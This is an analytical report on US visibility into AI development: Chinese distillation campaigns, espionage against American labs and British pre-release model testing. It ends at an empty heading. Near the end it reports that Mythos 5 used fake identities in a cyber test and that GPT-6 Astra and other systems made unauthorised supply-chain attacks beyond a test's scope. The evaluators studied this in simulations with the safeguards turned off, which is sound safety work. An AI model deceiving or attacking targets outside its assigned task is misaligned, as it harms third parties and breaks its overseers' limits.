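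So at least part of what Washington knows about Chinese labs comes from American companies. Sharing this evidence is lawful because the companies consent to it. The evidence is useful because a lab's requests show which skills it wants to improve and sometimes how it trains, but they reveal little about how many chips the lab has or how good its best internal model is. The government sees this evidence only if a company looks for it and then decides to share it.

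Toner urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies to collect more of their own evidence. She wanted to know whether Chinese companies coordinated their campaigns, whether their government helped, and whether private emails or memos set out plans. American companies can't answer these questions from traffic records, but spies in China might. The September statement about Beijing's likely awareness partly answers the question about government help, but no public evidence supports it.

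### How far to trust the logs

The companies making the accusations compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, a policy that it had long supported and that holds back its Chinese rivals. Blaming distillation also lets American labs explain in a flattering way why others are catching up. But the accusations are more credible because Anthropic had to admit that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks, and because OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns.

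Some good evidence also comes from outside American companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job adverts and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. As with DeepSeek's early papers, American analysts could have read much of this without secret sources. But published work on small models doesn't establish that a lab secretly used thousands of fraudulent accounts to train its best one.

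Another sign sometimes appears in the student model. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told Congress that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, and took this as evidence of large-scale distillation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because by 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model could have learned to do this from ordinary web pages.

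The logs are better evidence that the campaigns took place than of the totals. Anthropic had to decide which of the requests it received were distillation, and resellers had mixed those requests with other customers' traffic. Engineers at Chinese labs also use American models for ordinary work. The September advisory says that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to write and analyse its own software. That may break Anthropic's terms, but it isn't necessarily distillation, and counting ordinary work as distillation would make the total too high.

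The total would be too low if Anthropic missed some of the traffic. Some resellers automatically strip out information about the user, and a careful lab can spread its requests across several American companies, each of which sees only its own share. Anthropic attributed about 1 percent of the exchanges to DeepSeek, the lab that OpenAI had singled out less than two weeks earlier. DeepSeek may have preferred OpenAI's models or been better at hiding from Anthropic, and neither company could tell which from its own records. Outsiders can tell even less, because Anthropic published totals and descriptions but not the underlying logs.

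### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Toner's view is closer to theirs. She thought distillation clearly helped Chinese labs but was unlikely to be the only or even the main factor in their progress, and said that public information wasn't enough to determine its importance. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee on China that distillation did not fully explain the labs' progress. He pointed to published innovations that American researchers recognise, such as a DeepSeek technique for reducing computing and memory use that Z.ai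 has since adopted.

Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, argued the opposite. He said that the best Chinese models stay a few months behind American ones, and that independent innovation would be highly unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. But the lag has been less consistent than he suggests, ranging from four to 14 months by Epoch AI's measure. A fairly steady lag could also arise if Chinese researchers read American papers, hired people who knew the methods, or learned from each new product what was possible. Mahmood acknowledged that the effect of distillation is hard to estimate.

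The volume of data doesn't settle the question. Suppose that "billions of tokens" means ten billion:

10 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.07%

That would be its share of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training. DeepSeek began turning V3 into R1 with only a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. By that standard, even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek were plenty. The three agencies inferred from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the Chinese labs' work. The scale shows how much the labs wanted the data, but we can't infer from it how much the data improved their models.

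Timing is more informative for Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and closed off access for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to improve K3 near the end of training, but could hardly have built so large a model around them. Earlier American models may have contributed more, but Moonshot must still have had the chips and the skill to train the underlying model.

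The best test of how much the American data helped would compare the same model trained with and without it. Only the Chinese labs could run this test, and they have no reason to publish the results. American agencies might find similar evidence in a lab's internal messages. If Chinese models fall further behind after American companies block more accounts, that will suggest the data helped, although tighter chip controls could have the same effect.

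### The Chinese defence

At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation of American models could be intellectual-property theft. According to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. It said it was open to acting in cases of theft but made no concrete commitments.

The defence is right that distillation is a legitimate technique. Anthropic and the three American agencies say the same, and Reuters notes that it isn't illegal. Toner calls breaching the American companies' terms a contractual violation, but adds that recreating a competitor's training data might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. The defence doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which are the more serious part of the complaint. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper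 for manufacturers, but Reuters found that they don't instruct companies to distil American models.

### Sharing information about threats

Each company sees only its own traffic, so a reseller that looks harmless to Anthropic might be one that OpenAI has already banned. The obvious remedy is to share information, as the September advisory recommends that model developers, cloud companies and resellers do. Toner told the Senate that labs already share some information under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing for fear of antitrust liability. She asked the Justice Department to make clear that American labs may cooperate against distillation and other security threats.

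The government can also share information with the labs. In April, Kratsios said the administration would share intelligence with American AI companies about the campaigns and the tactics behind them, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Toner called for stronger voluntary programmes at CAISI and at the NSA's AI Security Center, and for quicker security clearances so that lab employees can see the relevant intelligence. Mahmood wanted the national security agencies to help companies that ask. The House report also recommends sharing threat information and penalising illicit extraction.

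Sharing evidence would make it more complete but also harder to weigh. If the NSA passes on a tip that began with Anthropic's logs, OpenAI may mistake it for independent confirmation. Everyone involved would need to record where each item came from. The shared records could also contain innocent customers' private requests, especially when resellers mix them with traffic from a lab that is distilling the model.

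The advisory suggests that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful, but a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies say that Chinese labs already check the quality of the answers they receive to detect such measures. Toner warned against policies aimed only at distillation, partly because they could divert resources from countering other threats, such as insiders and hackers who steal a lab's secrets directly.

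She also warned that intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information about risk. American labs have been willing to tell the US government what Chinese companies do with their models, and Toner wants them to be as forthcoming about the models themselves. She wants them to disclose test results, the goals they train into their models, why they think their safety measures are sufficient, and how far AI is automating their research. Little of this overlaps with the trade secrets a competitor would want, such as a model's design or training method. A lab could share the most sensitive parts only with the government, or let an independent auditor examine them at the lab. Toner added that anyone weighing the risk of disclosure should consider that this information is already on the companies' computers and vulnerable to espionage.

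## Foreign spying on American labs and what Washington may not know

Distillation only gives a Chinese lab access to models that American companies already offer to customers. To learn about an internal model, an outsider usually needs a source inside the company or a way into its computers. Foreign intelligence services are free to look for both, while the law largely stops American agencies from doing the same at home. A foreign government could therefore know about an American lab's newest model before the American government does.

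*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes this claim most directly, saying that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could at any moment be better informed than Washington about OpenAI's latest progress. Gladstone AI, which published the report, has advised the US government on AI and national security.

### What would have to be true

The claim is about who knows first. Suppose a lab finishes training a model, a foreign service learns about it on day *F*, and the lab's own government learns about it on day *H*. The claim is that *F* comes before *H*. For that to happen:

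1. A spy has to get into the lab and reach information about the model.
2. The lab has to miss the spy, or notice and not tell the government.
3. The government must have no other source, such as a briefing from the lab, a testing agreement or an intercepted foreign report.

Harris and Harris concentrate on whether spies are inside the labs. But even if every lab were full of spies, a lab that briefed officials as soon as it finished training a model would leave a foreign government almost no time to get ahead of Washington. Catching a spy matters less than it might seem, because a lab that reports an intruder to the FBI hasn't necessarily told the government about the model, although investigators will normally ask what the intruder could have seen.

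Any head start also ends by the time the lab releases the model. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview 42 days before the company released it to selected organisations. A spy who needed two weeks to get word out would have given a foreign government a lead of four weeks at most, and less if Anthropic briefed officials before the release. If a lab never releases a model, the lead could last much longer.

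A few weeks could still be valuable. National security professionals described a worrying scenario to Harris and Harris in which China sees that an American lab is close to a breakthrough, steals what it needs to reproduce the work, and then quietly sabotages the lab. An American government that didn't know about the breakthrough would have little reason to protect it.

### Linwei Ding and Google

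Google engineer Linwei (Leon) Ding carried out the best-documented theft from an American AI developer. He joined the company in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

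Soon after he started, the head of a young Chinese company offered him the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded Zhisuan, a Shanghai company that proposed to build software for training large models. He did not tell Google about the offer or about Zhisuan.

Google logged file transfers and compared employees' badge records with where they connected to its network from. It still took more than 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. In early December 2023 it noticed him uploading a new batch of files. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files. Later that month he resigned.

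On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, apparently from a tip, according to The Wire China. Its investigators only then checked his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China. The FBI made its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

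Google therefore had records of the theft long before anyone there examined them. The US government relied on Google to notice the theft, so it could hardly have known sooner.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen files ran to more than 2,000 pages and covered Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, its systems built on GPUs, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They would have helped a foreign government understand how Google trains models, but the charges don't mention any weights or test results. As publicly described, the files would not have shown how capable Google's best internal model was.

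One item comes close to the kind of early knowledge Harris and Harris had in mind. By April 2023 Ding had uploaded specifications for the sixth version of the TPU, and Google did not announce its sixth-generation chip until May 2024. Anyone with his files could have read about it at least a year early, while American officials would have had to ask Google.

But no public evidence shows that Chinese officials read the files. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out all the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's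 *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding's trade-secret convictions stand while he appeals. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

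The judge's ruling was about Ding's intentions, so it doesn't rule out that the files reached Beijing some other way. The case is good evidence that a lab can overlook a thief for a long time, but not that a foreign intelligence service was behind the theft. Ding's long success may be more worrying because he was so disorganised. He pitched the stolen work at an investor conference, which a trained spy would presumably not do.

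### The 2023 breach and the 2026 recording device at OpenAI

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design their models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). The New York Times reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had told its staff and board about the breach, but not the public or the FBI. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual and did not consider the breach a national security threat.

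They may have been right, but OpenAI made that judgement alone. The FBI was better placed to find out whether the hacker worked for a foreign government or had sold anything to one. If the executives were wrong, a foreign state could have had the material for more than a year before US officials read about the breach in a newspaper.

OpenAI behaved differently when it found a recording device in 2026. It reported the device to the FBI and fired the employee it suspected, according to Lacsina in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. Staff found the device on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its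 contents were encrypted. OpenAI worked out that it had been there for about two days.

That employee was Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. The authorities arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept private conversations. Ten days later, prosecutors alleged that he had Saudi backing and asked a judge to keep him in custody, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that they also alleged a Saudi military official had bought his wife and infant son's plane tickets to Saudi Arabia. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) adds that he is accused of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones.

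No court has tested these allegations at trial. Combs (2026) reports in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that Alfozan left custody on bond in November and that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case.

If prosecutors are right, this is the strongest public evidence so far that a foreign state has tried to listen to a frontier lab's leaders. Executives often used the room to discuss OpenAI's unpublished technical progress, its capabilities and its dealings with governments. A listener could have learned about an internal model and about how much OpenAI had told Washington. But when the arrest became public, it was unclear what, if anything, the device had recorded, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026). OpenAI found the device within days and called the FBI, so the device alone probably didn't give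 Riyadh much of a head start.

### Gladstone's statement about all the labs

Harris and Harris made a much broader claim. "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated," they wrote, adding in a footnote that other powers had probably penetrated them too. They based their report on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals, former government hackers, special forces operators and others.

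Gladstone's most alarming evidence comes from an earlier investigation, from 2022 to early 2024. Unnamed lab insiders told Gladstone that state actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A researcher said people at one lab joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. A former Defense Department official said that legislators would want to shut everything down if they knew how compromised one lab might be. Gladstone blacked out that lab's name and several other passages.

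Some of these people may have had direct knowledge of thefts, but readers can't tell which ones. The joke includes the word "probably". One former OpenAI researcher said the company's leaders knew China had probably penetrated it, but he said he was guessing at the reasons for their attitude and had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

Harris and Harris also point to public incidents, but these don't show that China has a source in every frontier lab. One is the Ding case. Another is a phishing campaign against OpenAI employees by a group believed to be Chinese, though OpenAI reported in 2024 that its security controls had stopped the emails from reaching staff's work accounts. A third is the theft of a Microsoft key that gave Chinese state-backed hackers access to sensitive cloud data. These incidents support the widely accepted claim that China wants American technology and is sometimes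 good at getting it.

Harris and Harris also note that a large fraction of researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, and that the CCP is known to use family and financial ties as leverage. Labs therefore have reason to protect staff from coercion. But these facts are weak evidence of how many employees have spied, and treating nationality as a sign of spying would cast suspicion on thousands of innocent people.

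The word "all" makes the statement particularly hard to support. American intelligence agencies use "almost certainly" for a probability of 95 to 99 percent. Suppose there are five frontier labs and each has a 95 percent chance of having been penetrated. If the chances are independent:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Being 95 percent sure about all five labs would require being about 99 percent sure about each, if the chances were independent. They aren't really, since the same service would probably use similar methods against every lab. Even so, good evidence about one or two labs would not be enough.

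Outsiders can't check the statement because Gladstone doesn't list the labs, dates and methods behind it, and a lab that found no spying couldn't prove there was none. The FBI could check some of it by investigating, and the NSA by looking for American labs' secrets in Chinese communications. "Penetrated" is also vague. It could mean that China has recruited a junior engineer, reads the chief executive's email or copies the weights of each new model. Only the last two would reliably tell Beijing about internal models early.

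The claim has spread anyway. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites Gladstone's report as documenting Chinese capabilities that "probably already provide access" to model weights and designs. He argues for government-audited data centres and security clearances at the labs with the riskiest models. His proposals may be sensible, but his article relies on Gladstone's report for evidence that China has penetrated the labs and adds no independent evidence.

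Gladstone's statement is best treated as informed opinion. China has probably tried to get into the leading labs, and has probably succeeded with at least one.

### How well the labs are protected

Labs' own security ratings offer better evidence about whether a foreign service could get in. In 2024 RAND published a scale of five security levels (SL) for protecting model weights. Each level should stop a stronger kind of attacker:

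| Level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's rough picture of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the best state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
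| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

According to AI Frontiers, Google stated in its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 that its security had "been aligned with RAND SL2". That is below the level meant to stop an insider like Ding, and well below the levels meant to stop a foreign intelligence service. Google and its competitors may have improved since, but no lab appears to have published a newer rating on RAND's scale. Anthropic uses its own scale. When it tightened its security in May 2025, Anthropic did not promise in its policy to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

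The labs have not claimed that they can keep out a determined state. Harris and Harris acknowledge that most labs improved their security somewhat after Gladstone's first investigation, but think the improvements fall short. AI Frontiers argues that competition discourages companies from doing more, because strict measures such as isolated networks are expensive and slow research.

Strong protection for weights would not necessarily keep a model's existence secret. A lab can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights, and a terabyte is hard to smuggle out unnoticed. But a foreign service could learn what the newest model can do from a photograph of a page of test results, or from an employee who remembers them. RAND designed its security levels to prevent the theft of weights, so even a lab at SL4 could lose this kind of information.

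### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-documented case of foreign spies learning a country's secrets before some of its own leaders did. By February 1945, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, had separately told Soviet intelligence about the plutonium bomb's implosion design. The design used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it set off a nuclear chain reaction. Other sources supplied plans for the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and material on enriching uranium.

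Harry Truman was not briefed on the atomic bomb when he became vice president in January 1945. In 1943, when he was leading a Senate investigation into wasteful war spending, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had persuaded him not to look into one of the bomb project's sites. Stimson told him briefly about a new explosive of enormous power on 12 April 1945, hours after Truman became president, and gave him a full briefing on 25 April with General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him that July.

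Soviet intelligence understood the basic idea of the implosion bomb before anyone had properly briefed the next American president. The bomb was being developed in a secret military programme with guarded sites and its own counterintelligence staff. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith contrasts that programme with today's much more open AI labs, whose employees travel, change jobs, publish research and work with outside contractors.

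However, the Manhattan Project belonged to the government. Franklin Roosevelt, Stimson and Groves knew about the bomb throughout, so the Soviet Union was never better informed than the American government as a whole. The project's leaders chose to keep it secret from Truman and most of Congress. No federal official today knows as much about OpenAI or Anthropic as Groves knew about the project. The whole government could therefore know as little about a private lab as Truman knew about the bomb, a situation for which the Manhattan Project offers no precedent.

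A bomb design stayed useful for years, while knowledge of an AI model's abilities can go out of date within months. The Soviets copied the American bomb design for their first test in 1949. They would probably have built a bomb within a few years anyway, but spying seems to have saved them some time. Using stolen AI methods takes a lot of compute, so Beijing could know exactly what an American lab had built and still be unable to match it soon.

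### What Congress heard in 2026

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on emerging threats on 21 July 2026, former officials urged the intelligence agencies to devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's main intelligence service would now be looking at frontier labs as well as government secrets. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser to President Trump, said counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because fighting terrorism had taken resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought AI could help detect human spies.

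The White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI from foreign threats. But Defense One notes that the White House had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one in its recent orders on quantum computing. Without one, it is less clear which agency a lab should call, or who is responsible if nobody calls.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, raised a different problem in later testimony to the same committee. A start-up can become strategically important within months, when a prototype works or the armed forces come to depend on its product. Feith called this crossing a "counterintelligence threshold" and said that Washington has "no systematic mechanism" for noticing when it happens. Officials often find out only because the company wins a defence contract, happens to meet the right people in government, or discovers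 an intruder or a disloyal employee, whereas Beijing is actively looking for such companies.

Feith was speaking about start-ups. His point applies less to OpenAI, which Washington already knows about, than to a small lab that finds a much more efficient way to train models. American officials could miss such a lab, as they overlooked DeepSeek despite its published papers. If an American equivalent kept its methods private, Chinese recruiters might know about it before any federal agency had a reason to contact it.

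He proposed that the intelligence agencies lead an effort to identify companies as they cross the threshold. The government would then offer them threat intelligence, a named contact, voluntary security assessments and help with vetting. Companies that took on classified work could face stronger obligations. Officials would have more contact with companies, and so more chances to learn about their technology. But the programme would mainly protect secrets, and a company could accept that protection without describing its best model.

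### Reasons for doubt

Stolen information is usually incomplete. Ding's files described chips, the 2023 hacker saw some internal messages, and a recorder in one room picks up only what people say there. An intelligence service has to piece such fragments together and cannot ask the lab what they mean, so its conclusions may be wrong or out of date. This is a strong reason to doubt that Beijing knows more about an American lab than Washington does, but a weaker reason to doubt that it knows about a particular model sooner, since a single reliable fragment could be enough for that.

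American agencies also have contracts with the labs and talk to them regularly. OpenAI told senior officials about its lead before releasing its first reasoning model. A former lab researcher told Harris and Harris that officials are "not even allowed to talk to people at the labs", but this is an exaggeration. US agencies may collect anything a company agrees to share, and Harris and Harris also mention the labs' deepening partnerships with national security agencies. The researcher's more troubling allegation is that labs were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. If that is true, officials mostly hear what management wants them to hear. Outsiders can't check the allegation because Harris and Harris name neither the researcher nor the labs.

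Finally, no public case meets all the conditions:

| Case | Did an outsider learn about models? | Did the lab miss it or keep quiet? | Did a foreign government benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | No sign of it; the files covered chips and data-centre software | Missed it for 19 months, then cooperated with the FBI | No public evidence |
| Hacker at OpenAI, 2023 | Yes, about how researchers design them | Noticed, but did not tell the FBI | No known ties |
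| Recording device at OpenAI, 2026 | Unclear | Found it in about two days and told the FBI | Prosecutors allege Saudi backing |

Even the 2023 breach, where OpenAI kept quiet, doesn't show that officials lacked another source on the models concerned.

The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence against the claim. The public hears about spies who get caught, and a service with a good source in a lab would work hard to keep it secret. American agencies that discovered the source might also stay quiet, to watch it or feed it false information. But the same reasoning could explain a lack of evidence for almost any claim about spying, so it doesn't support this one.

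An agency with access to labs' disclosures to officials and to intercepted foreign reports could test the claim by checking which mentioned a model first. If the foreign report came first, Washington might have learned about an American model by spying on another country.

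## British testing of American models before release

Foreign governments can sometimes get access to unreleased American models without spying. The leading American labs have let Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test new models before release, with the US government's knowledge. In spring 2026, UK AISI's testers could use one that some American agencies apparently could not.

### How UK AISI gets access

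Britain set up UK AISI within its science and technology department in 2023, after the first international AI safety summit. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to an early government description, its functions include testing models before and after deployment and sharing information with policymakers and other countries. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute is not a regulator and publishes only selected results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive details. The British government may therefore know more about a model than it has published.

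Labs give access voluntarily, partly because they benefit from it. The AI Security Institute describes working with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix vulnerabilities in their systems. The institute's lack of legal power may also make labs more willing. If its testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and ministers, but they can't fine anyone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that labs are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

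Testers need more access than an ordinary customer gets. Labs add safeguards to the models they sell, including classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Testers need a version with the safeguards switched off to find out what the model could do for someone who got around them. They can also attack the safeguards more effectively if they know how the safeguards work, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given the institute non-public tools and details for this purpose. Testers also need time, and labs give outside evaluators anything from none before a release to more than 20 working days.

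### What the testers learned about Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test on the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. In capture-the-flag puzzles, a model must break into a system and find hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The harder test was The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The British and American institutes appear to have used The Last Ones again for Kimi K3 in July.

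If every attempt had the same chance of success, three successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in the failed attempts.

It also allows comparisons over time. K3 averaged 17 steps. If the testers gave the models similar budgets, K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, which was then five months old.

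The April results could understate or overstate Mythos Preview's ability to attack networks. The testers capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving at that limit. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Mythos Preview also failed a simulation called Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

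Early access is more valuable when models are improving quickly. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth in a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

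The institute did not list anything Anthropic had withheld. But these tests covered only hacking, and they couldn't show whether a stronger model was already in training. The lab also decides when outside testing starts, so Anthropic chose how much of its staff's six-week head start to share with British testers.

### American agencies and Mythos Preview

UK AISI probably had access to Mythos Preview before 7 April. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes a later model as the first from Anthropic that the institute could not evaluate before release.

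American agencies were in a more awkward position because Anthropic and the Defense Department had fallen out over the use of AI models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. As RUSI recounts, the government then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. In early May the White House was planning guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and start using Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). This suggests that some agencies that wanted Mythos Preview were not using it in April.

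Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have published a list of the agencies that did have access to the model, so outsiders can't compare them with UK AISI one by one. The designation also did not necessarily stop an intelligence agency or a testing centre from examining the model, and Anthropic had worked with CAISI on earlier models. The evidence suggests that British testers were ahead of some American departments, but not that the British government knew more than the US government as a whole.

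An American department without access could also have asked the British what they had found. In April 2024, the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and to share research insights and access to models. This makes Britain's early access much less worrying for Washington than a foreign spy's would be.

Most other allies had less access than Britain. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported in May that European governments were still seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security tests.

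### The June directive

On 2 June the White House published an executive order creating a voluntary arrangement for the US government to see certain new models before any "trusted partner" does. A classified threshold determines which models it covers.

Ten days later, the US government used a compulsory power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. RUSI reports that the Commerce Department cited national security and disagreed with Anthropic about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because it was difficult to comply with, the company cut off access for all its customers.

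Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that the ban extended to foreign staff at other American companies and to cyber defenders in partner countries. Read literally, the ban also applied to British testers at UK AISI. The department first restored access for some trusted American firms, as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported on 27 June, and then lifted the directive on 30 June.

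The ban had lasted 18 days, but the White House continued to influence who received new models. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that, at about the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to a handful of American organisations that the White House had approved. OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict it. By mid-July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from both labs.

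### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a set of American organisations on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit the model. In July, the institute had published a finding that Mythos 5 used fake identities in a cyber test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that Anthropic had neither explained its decision nor linked it to that finding, so it is unclear whether the company was avoiding another embarrassing result.

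A better explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had also said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to more "domestic and international partners".

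Butcher writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) that the White House's order prompted Anthropic to withhold the model. That is plausible, but he dates the order to September and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so the order may have come too late to affect the decision. A senior administration official told Politico that American review had been the policy "with every new frontier model", so Anthropic may have been following an older understanding. The company declined to comment.

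OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did reach British testers before its public release. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published four days after Politico's story, examines a worrying behaviour. Several AI systems, when asked only to complete a cyber security test, had attacked real targets outside it. Some had made supply-chain attacks, which compromise software or services that other people rely on. The institute used a second AI system to simulate the whole test environment, so that nothing GPT-6 Astra did could cause real harm, and turned off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks.

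In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. That was useful to know before millions of people could use the model. However, the results show what the model attempts without its classifiers, and it may have noticed that it was in a simulation.

OpenAI could have complied with the White House's request and still given Britain the model early. American testers might already have finished with it, or OpenAI might have shared it before the request. Going first doesn't necessarily mean that allies have to wait until after release. Suppose a lab has a finished model for *T* days before release, the American review takes *U* days, and the British one takes *K*. If the British must wait for the Americans to finish, they can complete their work before release only if:

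*U* + *K* ≤ *T*

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its restricted release. A British evaluation of 20 working days would take up 28 of those days, leaving 14 for the American review. If the American review took longer, Britain would have to rush its tests or finish them after release, unless the lab was willing to delay the launch.

### The reversal and what followed

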